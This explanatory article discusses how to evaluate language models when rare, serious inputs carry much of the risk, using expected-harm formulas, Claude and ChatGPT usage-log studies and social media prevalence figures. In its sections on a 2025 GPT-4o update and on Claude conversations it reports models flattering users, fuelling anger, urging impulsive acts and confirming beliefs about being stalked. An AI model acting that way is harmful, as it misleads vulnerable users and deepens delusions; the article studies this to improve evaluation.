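# Evaluating AI models when rare inputs carry most of the risk

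## Why an average score can hide most of the risk

Before a company releases a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), it tests the model on a set of sample inputs, and people or another model mark each response as acceptable or not. A standard set of such inputs is called a benchmark. The headline result is usually an average, such as a 2% failure rate, that counts every item equally. But people ask chatbots for recipes far more often than they write to them during a suicidal crisis, and a bad reply does far more damage in the crisis.

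*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found that overall accuracy could conceal performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases. These subsets were often rare, though poor labels and subtle visual features also contributed to the gaps. Safety testing of language models still mostly relies on simple averages. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

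### Expected harm

The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs a model receives in real use, including how often each kind occurs. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats this mix as part of any claim about a deployed system. For example, test results for a self-driving car hold for the roads, weather and traffic it drove in, and a wider claim needs more evidence.

Three more quantities go with it. The failure rate, f, is the share of responses that show a defined fault, either overall or on one kind of input. Severity, s, is how much harm one failure does, on a stated scale. Expected harm is what the two produce together across the traffic. For each kind of input, multiply its traffic share p by its failure rate and its severity, then add up the results:

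E[f·s] = Σ p·f·s

The E stands for an average over the deployment distribution, so E[f] is the ordinary average failure rate. How far E[f] can stand in for expected harm depends on the covariance of f and s, a measure of whether the two rise and fall together:

Cov(f,s) = E[(f − E[f])·(s − E[s])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[f·s] − E[f]·E[s], and moving one term across gives

E[f·s] = E[f]·E[s] + Cov(f,s)

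E[s] depends only on the traffic and the severity scale, so it is the same for every model. If the covariance is zero, meaning that a model fails no more or less often on serious inputs than on others, expected harm is the average failure rate times E[s]. The average is then enough to rank models and to track one model over time. The average understates the harm if the model fails more often on serious inputs, which makes the covariance positive, and overstates it if the model fails less often on them.

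*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the same idea from older engineering work on risk. Its safety score for AI agents (models that act through software tools) is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of the violations that occur. The product needs no covariance term because the average is taken only over actual violations, so it already reflects where the model fails.

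A model update can reduce errors by different amounts on high-stakes and other questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update of two ChatGPT models, compares their factual errors with those of an earlier model on three sets of difficult prompts, one of which consists of high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on all three sets, so expected harm falls by about 60% whatever severity one assigns to the errors in each set. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer errors on the high-stakes set but only about 30% fewer on the other two. Luna's reduction in expected harm therefore depends on how much weight the high-stakes questions get, which can't be determined from error rates alone.

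### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an evaluator divides a chatbot's traffic into three groups, called strata: routine conversations, requests for personal advice, and crises. One unit of harm is the harm from one failed routine conversation.

| | Routine | Personal advice | Crisis | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Severity of a failure | 1 | 20 | 5,000 | average 6.93 |
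| Model A, failure rate | 2% | 2% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Model B, failure rate | 3% | 3% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Model A, expected harm | 0.019 | 0.0196 | 0.5 | 0.539 |
| Model B, expected harm | 0.0285 | 0.0294 | 0.05 | 0.108 |

A has a lower average failure rate than B, 2.0% against 3.0%, but its expected harm per conversation is five times as high. In 100,000 conversations, A fails about 2,008 times. Ten of those failures happen in crises, and they account for 93% of the harm.

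In the covariance formula, the reversal comes from the covariance term. Average failure rate times average severity is 0.139 for A and 0.208 for B, so A is still ahead on that product. But A's covariance adds 0.399, because A fails most where failure is worst, while B's subtracts 0.100. A model with the lower average failure rate loses its lead whenever the gap in covariance is larger than the gap between the products, and here it is about seven times as large.

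This result depends heavily on the 5,000 figure. With everything else fixed, B does less harm only if a failed crisis conversation counts for more than about 214 failed routine ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. With those weights on the three strata, A would do less harm.

Each severity in the table is also an average, and using a typical loss instead of the mean can understate expected harm. Yu and colleagues roughly estimate that copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform about $10,000 a year. They multiply the number of queries by the prevalence of risky requests, the failure rate, the chance of enforcement and the loss per case. For the loss, they use a typical US court award of about $32,000; an award two standard deviations higher, on a logarithmic scale, is $2.9 million. They present the result as exposure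 under typical conditions, but expected harm depends on the mean award, which is about thirteen times the typical one if the awards are roughly lognormal. Using the mean would raise the yearly figure to about $130,000.

### Three faults of an average

An average score can be misleading because it weights every failure equally, because the test inputs differ from real use, or because the test contains too few serious cases to measure. Each problem needs a different remedy, and rarity by itself causes only the last one.

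Equal weighting makes the average misleading in the example. A benchmark with exactly the right traffic mix and unlimited size would still report 2.0% and 3.0%. Rabanser and colleagues make the same complaint about agents, where a harmless formatting error and a deleted file can lower the success rate by the same amount. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon", meaning that they lie at the extreme end of a distribution, among the rarest or worst cases. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Reporting safety separately only partly solves the problem. Their severity weights run from 0.25 for a low violation to 1 for a high one, so that agent would still get a safety score of 0.99. A severity scale has to be wide enough for a catastrophe to noticeably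 change the total.

A mismatch between test inputs and real traffic can make a score too high or too low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives two figures for harassment. On prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly, about 18% of responses broke the rules. On a sample resembling ordinary traffic, the estimate was 0.056% of conversation turns, roughly 300 times lower. OpenAI warns there, and again in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports hard-prompt results alongside a forecast for ordinary use of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns.

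The error can also make a model look better than it is. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites a health application in which language models reached 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment, though part of that drop comes from how the test defined success rather than from the input mix. Rankings can be wrong too. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves that how far score differences between models can be distorted depends on the distance between the benchmark's distribution of difficulty and the distribution one cares about. In the invented example, a test with equal numbers of routine, advice and crisis conversations would give A a failure rate of 4.7% and B one of 2.3%. The test would pick B, the less harmful model, but only because oversampling crises happens to act as a crude severity weight, and neither percentage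 would describe real use.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test inputs to the real ones. Without that link, all the failures could come from inputs that the test almost never includes but users send constantly. Kaur also compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of word overlap, prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity of 0.18, while benchmark prompts and real queries had a similarity of only 0.057. The real queries came from ordinary use, however, so the harmful prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

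A test may also include too few serious cases. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on 1 input in 1,000, a test of 520 independent prompts will show no failures 59% of the time. In the invented example, an evaluator who draws 1,000 conversations at random from traffic can expect one crisis, and has a 37% chance of getting none. A's crisis failures occur once in 10,000 conversations. By Kaur's figures, it takes about 30,000 independent trials to bring the chance of missing a failure that rare below 5%. B's crisis failures are ten times rarer, so they would take about 300,000 trials.

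Rarity causes this shortage of data, but it doesn't cause the other two faults, which are weighting all failures equally and testing on the wrong mix of inputs. If all failures were equally bad and the test inputs came straight from real traffic, the average failure rate would measure expected harm (up to a constant), however rare some inputs were. The only problem would be noise in the estimates for the rare kinds, which the evaluator could fix by collecting more data, or by deliberately including extra crises in the sample and correcting for them afterwards. More data doesn't fix equal weighting or a wrong mix, and either can make an average misleading even when serious inputs are half of all traffic.

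### Three claims about rare inputs

People who argue for testing rare inputs often conflate three claims: that severe failures are rarer than mild ones, that rare kinds of input have higher stakes than common kinds, and that rare kinds of input account for most of the total harm. Only the third claim means that rare inputs dominate the risk, and it does not follow from the other two.

There is some direct evidence that severe failures are rarer. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models through simulated customer-service tasks and found that high-severity violations were rare and that wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation. But this result doesn't show which inputs trigger severe failures. An agent that processes refunds might erase a customer's record once in ten thousand refunds. A search through unusual requests would not find this failure, because the request that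 triggers it is ordinary.

Rare inputs don't always account for most of a model's expected harm, even when their stakes are much higher. In the invented example, a crisis failure is 5,000 times as severe as a routine one, but crises account for only 46% of Model B's expected harm because B handles them well. With the same traffic and severities, they account for 93% of Model A's. So whether rare inputs carry most of the risk can depend on the model as well as on its users.

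Authors sometimes assume that rare inputs carry most of the risk without measuring it. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) states that in high-stakes settings tail events "often dominate practical risk", but also that its method does not estimate real-world harm rates. The paper scores 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and compares each model's mean risk score with its mean over the worst 5% of prompts. The abstract reports more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar averages, but the effect looks smaller in the main results: Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have means of 0.46 and 0.45, and tail scores of 3.50 and 3.78. Ranking all 11 models by the mean instead of the tail swaps only those two. The worst 5% of prompts account for between about a fifth and about half of each model's total score, and for a majority in only one model. These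 figures are rough, because the scores are meant for ordering responses and the prompts are not a sample of traffic, but they suggest that the worst prompts can contribute a disproportionate amount of the risk without contributing most of it.

A rare kind of input does as much total harm as a common one only if its severity and failure rate make up for its smaller share of traffic. Yu and colleagues combined refusal rates on AIR 2024, a benchmark of requests a model should decline, with the prevalence of each kind of request in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. GPT-4o failed to refuse 19% of self-harm prompts and 50% of sexual ones. Self-harm made up 0.05% of the real traffic and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying failure rate by prevalence gives about one self-harm failure in 10,600 queries and one sexual-content failure in 34. A self-harm failure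 would have to be some 300 times as harmful as a sexual-content failure for the two categories to weigh the same. Plenty of people would accept that ratio, at least for the worst cases. The comparison also depends on WildChat's prevalence figures, and Yu and colleagues warn that the collection has sampling biases.

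## What usage logs show about rare and serious conversations

Companies that run chatbots can measure what share of conversations are serious, because their logs include ordinary conversations as well as troubling ones. They can learn much less about harm from the logs, because most of it happens after the user has closed the chat.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which an exchange leads users to form false beliefs about the world, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

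A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as those about debugging code or looking up facts. It also removed attempts at misuse, so the results don't cover harm that users intend. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measure the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four measure circumstances that might make distortion more likely: the user's treatment of the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

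On the scale for beliefs, which the study calls reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. Severe vulnerability means something like an acute crisis or an imminent threat to the user's safety. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives approximate rates for each level:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
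|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,800 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe vulnerability was more common, at roughly 1 in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severe vulnerability.

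Severe cases are rarer than mild ones in every row, as people who worry about rare inputs usually assume. This is partly because of how severity is defined. On the dependence scale, for example, "severe" means users who cannot function without the AI, and a looser definition would have produced more severe cases. But the definitions don't fully determine how common each level is, since moderate authority projection was rarer than severe.

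To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, for 350 labels in total. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. Coming within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a severe case graded as moderate counts as a success, and grader errors of that size can change a rate of 1 in 1,300 a lot. The screening step adds a smaller error. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it threw out about 12% of those rated moderate or severe on any scale, so the true rates are probably a little higher.

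These ratings mostly describe potential for harm. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus 4.5 also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. It found distorted beliefs that users had adopted or acted on in 0.048% of all conversations, regretted actions in 0.018%, and no cases for value judgements. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since users who regret taking advice may not come back to say so, and users who have adopted a false belief don't usually know it. But they could test this part of the grading on only a handful of examples.

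### Which topics the serious conversations come from

Software development makes up about 40% of Claude.ai use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations have moderate or severe distortion potential. The rate for conversations about relationships and lifestyle is about 8% in the paper's text and about 9.5% in Anthropic's published chart. Multiplying each topic's share of use by its rate gives a rough estimate of how many of the conversations with moderate or severe potential come from that topic.

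The chart gives several rates only as "under 1%" and the share of each smaller topic only as under about 8%. The table uses 0.5% and 5% in their place, marked with asterisks.

| Topic | Share of use | Rate | Flagged per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 40% | near 0 | 0 |
| Education and career | 38% | 0.5%* | 19 |
| Business and finance | 26% | 1.2% | 31 |
| Science and technology | 17% | 0.5%* | 8.5 |
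| Creative arts | 14% | 0.5%* | 7 |
| Relationships and lifestyle | 5%* | 9.5% | 47.5 |
| Society and culture | 5%* | 6.2% | 31 |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5%* | 5.6% | 28 |
| Legal and government | 5%* | 3% | 15 |
| Entertainment and media; other | 5%* each | 0.5%* | 5 |

One conversation can have several topics, so the shares add up to more than 100% and the last column counts some conversations more than once. With that caveat, relationships, society, healthcare and law account for about 12% of the topic labels but about 63% of the flagged total. The 63% figure assumes that each of these four topics has 5% of use. It falls to 51% if each has 3% and rises to 73% if each has 8%. In the least favourable combination, where each has 3% and all the "under 1%" rates are close to 1%, it is 41%.

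The less common topics probably hold more than half of the flagged conversations, but they aren't very rare. Relationships account for 5% of use, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 50 on that topic, which is enough to notice a serious problem. Uncommon topics aren't always risky. Entertainment and media is also a small topic, but under 1% of its conversations are flagged, so an evaluator who looked for unusual topics would also spend time on low-risk conversations.

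Counting flagged conversations also treats moderate and severe ones as equal. If mild, moderate and severe reality distortion are weighted 1:8:24, as harms are in the medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM*, severe cases contribute about 27% of the total and moderate ones nearly half. With the same weights, severe cases of action distortion contribute only 4%. For severe cases to make up half of the total, each would have to count as much as about 65 mild ones for reality distortion and about 550 for action distortion. But the benchmark's weights were designed for medical errors, and may greatly understate how much worse severe delusions are than mild ones.

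The study offers some support for the worry that models fail more where failure is worse (a positive covariance). Moderate or severe distortion potential was more common when users were more vulnerable, and conversations with that potential were also more likely to show signs of actual harm. Some of this association may come from the method, since the same model judged both the user's vulnerability and how badly the conversation went from the same transcript. Vulnerable users may also ask for different things. Still, a model's failure rate with stable users seems to be a poor guide to its failure rate with users in crisis.

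These shares don't carry over directly to other products, so each company needs to measure its own traffic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports OpenAI data in which coding help makes up 4.6% of requests to ChatGPT and practical advice 28.1%. OpenAI's categories don't match Anthropic's, but with so little coding and so much advice, ChatGPT presumably has a larger share of personal conversations than Claude.ai does.

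### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The last column of the table converts these rates to numbers of people, assuming a billion weekly users.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
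| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the figures came out in October 2025. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the first two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026).

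The conversion also assumes that the rates haven't changed since October 2025, and they may well have. Sharma and colleagues graded a second set of over 500,000 Claude conversations, which users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Rates of moderate and severe distortion potential rose over that period, both overall and within the riskiest topics. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had changed, different people had started giving feedback, or users had become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

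OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve, because these conversations are so rare that a small change in how they are detected can greatly change the estimate. It compares detecting them to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Clinicians who judged whether the model's responses were acceptable agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

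The table gives only one part of expected harm, the share of traffic. It counts people in trouble, including those ChatGPT answered well. OpenAI does report that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in real traffic by an estimated 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But it doesn't give the rates before or after, and a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader passed 91% of the new model's responses, up from 77% for the previous version. Those conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, so the new model's 9% failure rate on them can't be used as its failure rate in real traffic.

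Other safeguards around these conversations can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report which found that the system for warning parents about teenagers at risk had not alerted them.

### Many people at low risk

An old argument from public health gives evaluators a reason not to conclude from numbers like these that they should concentrate on the most serious conversations. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* traces the argument to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who coined the term "prevention paradox" for diseases where most of the burden comes from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them.

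Rose's example was Down's syndrome. In the figures Rose used, mothers aged 40 or over had about 14 affected babies per 1,000 births, about 20 times the rate of 0.7 for mothers under 30. But the older mothers had only 1% of all births and so 13% of the affected babies, while mothers under 30 had 78% of births and 51% of the affected babies. A programme limited to the older mothers would have missed most cases.

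Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, found the same pattern in a group of people followed for 29 years. Most dementia cases occurred in people at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed it.

The condition for a small group to dominate is easy to write down. Let p be the group's share of conversations, and let r be the expected harm in one of its conversations divided by the expected harm in one of the others. The group's share of all harm is then

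p·r / (p·r + 1 − p)

and this is more than half only if r is greater than (1 − p)/p. For 1% of births the threshold is 99. Mothers aged 40 or over had roughly 15 times the risk of all other mothers, which is well short of it.

The threshold is 299 for conversations with a severely vulnerable user (1 in 300) and 1,999 for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts (0.05%). These thresholds are high but not absurd, because the ratio r combines severity with the failure rate. If a model fails ten times as often with severely vulnerable users as with everyone else, each failure needs to be only about 30 times as bad to reach the first threshold. But r depends on the average severity of all poor replies to people in crisis. A reply that contributes to a death is worse than thousands of bad recipes, but most poor replies don't contribute to one.

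In this respect chatbots may differ from the diseases that Rose had in mind. A baby with Down's syndrome counts as one case whatever the mother's age, so a high-risk group can make up for its small size only through a higher rate. Chatbot failures range from a clumsy sentence to encouraging suicide, and this range in severity makes it easier for a small group to account for most of the harm. Even within medicine the paradox doesn't always hold. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that when many cases arise in a high-risk group, it can be more efficient to concentrate on that group. Which strategy is better depends on how the risk is spread, and the published chatbot logs don't yet give r.

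### A fault in ordinary use

In April 2025 a mild fault in an OpenAI model reached a very large number of people, the kind of failure one would expect from Rose's argument. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

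The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

Before the release, results from the usual test sets and from a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm it, and released the update because users in the trial had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

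Sharma and colleagues' later results help explain why the trial was misleading. Among the Claude conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe distortion potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It fell below average only when there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, which often came with expressions of regret. User ratings can therefore make conversations with this kind of harm look better than average.

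Focusing tests on rare, high-stakes prompts might not have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks already included questions about suicide and health, and the company still released the update. But the episode doesn't support relying on average scores either, because they couldn't reflect a fault that nobody had measured. A sycophancy test on a few hundred everyday conversations might have caught it, because the fault was common.

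The failures were spread across ordinary use, but the serious harm may have been concentrated among a small number of users. If OpenAI's later figure of 0.15% already applied in April 2025, about 750,000 of those 500 million weekly users were showing signs of suicidal planning or intent in a typical week. Flattery that only irritates most people could be dangerous for someone in that group, or for someone with a developing delusion. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how the harm was distributed.

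An evaluator may need to test both ordinary conversations and crises to understand a single fault. Testing ordinary conversations reveals with little effort that the model has become more agreeable, but the evaluator needs the crisis tests to see what that agreeableness does when a user is vulnerable.

### Messages, conversations and people

All of these rates depend on whether one counts messages or users, and over what period. In OpenAI's figures, signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users. The share of users is higher because a person is counted after one such message in the week, however many other messages they send. Counting over a month instead of a week would raise the share of users further, while the share of messages would stay about the same.

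The suicide figures differ in definition as well as in unit. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Dividing one share by the other therefore doesn't give the number of such messages each person sends.

Sharma and colleagues count conversations, so a single question about a train timetable has the same weight as a 200-message exchange. Many of the serious cases are long. In one group of severe conversations, which ran for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that other people were stalking or watching them. Users began with a suspicion, took each confirmation as proof, and built a larger story from it. Most of the groups of similar conversations that the researchers examined for reality distortion escalated in this way. Distortion of value judgements and actions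 was more often stable, with users repeatedly asking for verdicts or scripts.

Mild failures can also add up to a more serious one over a long conversation. Under the study's grading rules, a conversation with a sustained pattern of mild distortions is rated moderate, even if no single reply would be. So some of the rarer, more serious conversations consist of common, minor failures repeated many times in a row with the same person. An evaluator who grades each reply separately would record only mild failures.

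A short test can miss this kind of failure altogether. Suppose a model gives a poor reply 1% of the time, independently at each turn. A test with one turn per conversation finds a 1% failure rate, but a 50-turn conversation has a 39% chance of containing at least one poor reply. Real failures aren't independent, because once a model has agreed with a false belief, that agreement is part of the input for its next reply. Poor replies therefore cluster, so fewer conversations contain any, but the ones that do can go much further wrong. For this reason, OpenAI now has a separate set of difficult long conversations, and it estimates that its models stayed over 95% reliable in them.

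Even a whole conversation may be too small a unit of analysis. Sharma and colleagues had access only to single transcripts, so a user who came back every night with the same delusion would look like several unrelated people. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. The best unit depends on the harm. Counting messages makes sense for wrong drug doses, because one message can cause the harm. For dependence or a growing delusion, evaluators would want to follow the same person for weeks.

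## What content moderation figures show

Social media platforms had to choose a unit of measurement some years before chatbot companies did. Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), YouTube and Pinterest all chose to count views, where one view is one person seeing one post or video once. Their figures provide a second way to test whether the most serious harms are also the rarest.

### From removals to views

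The platforms' first public reports mostly counted removals. By April 2021, YouTube (2021) had reported removing more than 83 million videos and 7 billion comments since its reports began in 2018. These counts are hard to interpret because they rise both when moderators get better at finding forbidden material and when users post more of it.

Platforms also publish a proactive rate, which is the share of removed material that the company found before any user reported it. Facebook's rate for hate speech had passed 97% by 2021. But if a company finds 97 posts itself, users report three and another thousand go unnoticed, its proactive rate is still 97%. Facebook (2021) gave this blindness to missed material as a reason for treating prevalence as its most important metric:

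prevalence = views of violating content / all views

Counting views gives more weight to material that many people see. Schultz (2018), then Facebook's head of analytics, argues in *Hard Questions* that hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech seen 10 times in 30 minutes, so the time a post stays up is a poor measure of harm. Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

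### How platforms estimate prevalence

No company can have people check billions of views, so platforms estimate prevalence from samples. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes its procedure. Meta samples views from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of viewing, either at random or by strata. In a random sample of views, a post with a million views is a million times as likely to come up as a post with one. At least two people label each item, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta then estimates the rate for all views, weighting each stratum by its share of viewing if the sample was stratified, and usually publishes a range. A prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% means that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content.

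YouTube's version is the Violative View Rate, a single figure covering all violations except spam. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the rate from their decisions. The first published rate, in April 2021, was 0.16–0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017.

A random sample of views contains few violations when violations are rare, and so most of the labelling effort goes on harmless posts. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this. Pinterest already has models that give each post a risk score, and it uses the scores to decide which posts to label. The chance of drawing a post is proportional to

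w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views the post got that day and s is its risk score. The exponents ν and γ set how much each of these matters, and the small constant ε keeps low-scoring posts in the running. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, Pinterest samples by views alone. With both at 1, a post with ten times the risk score of an equally popular post is about ten times as likely to come up.

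Pinterest then corrects for having favoured risky posts. If p is the chance of drawing a post, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

prevalence ≈ Σ(C·Y/p) / Σ(C/p)

with both sums taken over the sample. Dividing by p supplies the importance weight, the factor that undoes the oversampling. The post that was ten times as likely to come up counts for a tenth as much when it does. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't push it systematically up or down.

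Across three unnamed Pinterest policies, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. The gain in precision can be smaller, because posts that the risk model wrongly scores as safe are rarely sampled but count heavily when they are, so a few of them can shift a day's estimate.

Pinterest uses a language model for most of the labelling, at about 5% of the cost of human review. On test sets labelled by policy experts, the model performed about as well as Pinterest's human reviewers. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5–6.5% in a policy's prevalence from one week to the next. But Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily swings come less from sampling than from ambiguous cases and shifts in what people post about, and more labels don't help with those. They also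 found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company can't simply use those reports in place of measuring prevalence.

### Are the gravest types the least viewed?

Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential and YouTube combines all violations in its figures, so Meta is the main source for comparing types of violation. The table shows Facebook's figures for the last quarter of 2021, including how many pieces of content Meta acted on, usually by removing them or covering them with a warning.

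| Type of violation | Share of views | Pieces acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million |
| Violence and incitement | 0.03–0.04% | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.03–0.04% | 25.2 million |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.03% | 27.3 million |
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million |
| Terrorist propaganda | at most 0.05% | 7.7 million |
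| Suicide and self-injury | at most 0.05% | 6.1 million |
| Sale of drugs | at most 0.05% | 4.0 million |
| Sale of firearms | at most 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Child sexual exploitation | not published | 19.8 million |

The 0.05% limit in the "at most" rows is higher than the measured rates for nudity and hate speech, so those rows may not have the lowest rates. From these figures alone, people could have seen terrorist propaganda more often than hate speech.

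Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) put graphic violence at 25 views per 10,000 and nudity at 11 to 14, compared with fewer than three each for terrorism and for child nudity and sexual exploitation. So in early 2019, people viewed the two graver types less often than the two milder ones. By late 2021, the measured rates for the milder types had fallen to about 3 per 10,000, while the upper limit for terrorism was 5, so the later figures don't show whether terrorism was still viewed less.

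Meta's newest figures reverse the earlier change. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of Facebook views and 0.14–0.15% of Instagram views in the second quarter of 2026, and nudity made up 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views. If the 2021 limits still hold, terrorist and suicide content is again viewed less on Facebook than either violent and graphic content or nudity.

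Trust and safety professionals expect the same pattern. *Implementing Safety by Design*, part of the Trust & Safety Professional Association's curriculum, teaches that the most severe harms are generally less common than less severe abuse such as spam, but it gives no figures.

Content that people rarely view may still be posted often. Meta acted on 19.8 million pieces of content for child sexual exploitation in that quarter of 2021, more than for hate speech and more than twice as many as for bullying. It found 99% of them before any user reported them. Some of the difference in these counts may come from detection, since software recognises copies of known abuse images far more easily than it recognises bullying. Even so, a great deal of this material reached the platform, and people seem to have seen little of it because Meta took it down.

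In the expected harm calculation, a platform's prevalence figure is closer to traffic share multiplied by failure rate than to traffic share alone. Prevalence can be low because few people attempt something harmful or because safeguards stop nearly all the attempts. In the second case, a small weakening of the safeguards could expose many more people, so a type of harm with very low prevalence may still need a lot of testing.

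### Why the gravest types get only an upper limit

Facebook's samples often contained too few violations to estimate a rate, and sometimes none, for child exploitation, terrorism, suicide and self-injury, and the sale of drugs and firearms (Rosen, 2019, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*). Facebook instead published an upper limit of 0.04% for each category. Rosen warns that such a limit can change by a few hundredths of a percentage point without any real change on the platform.

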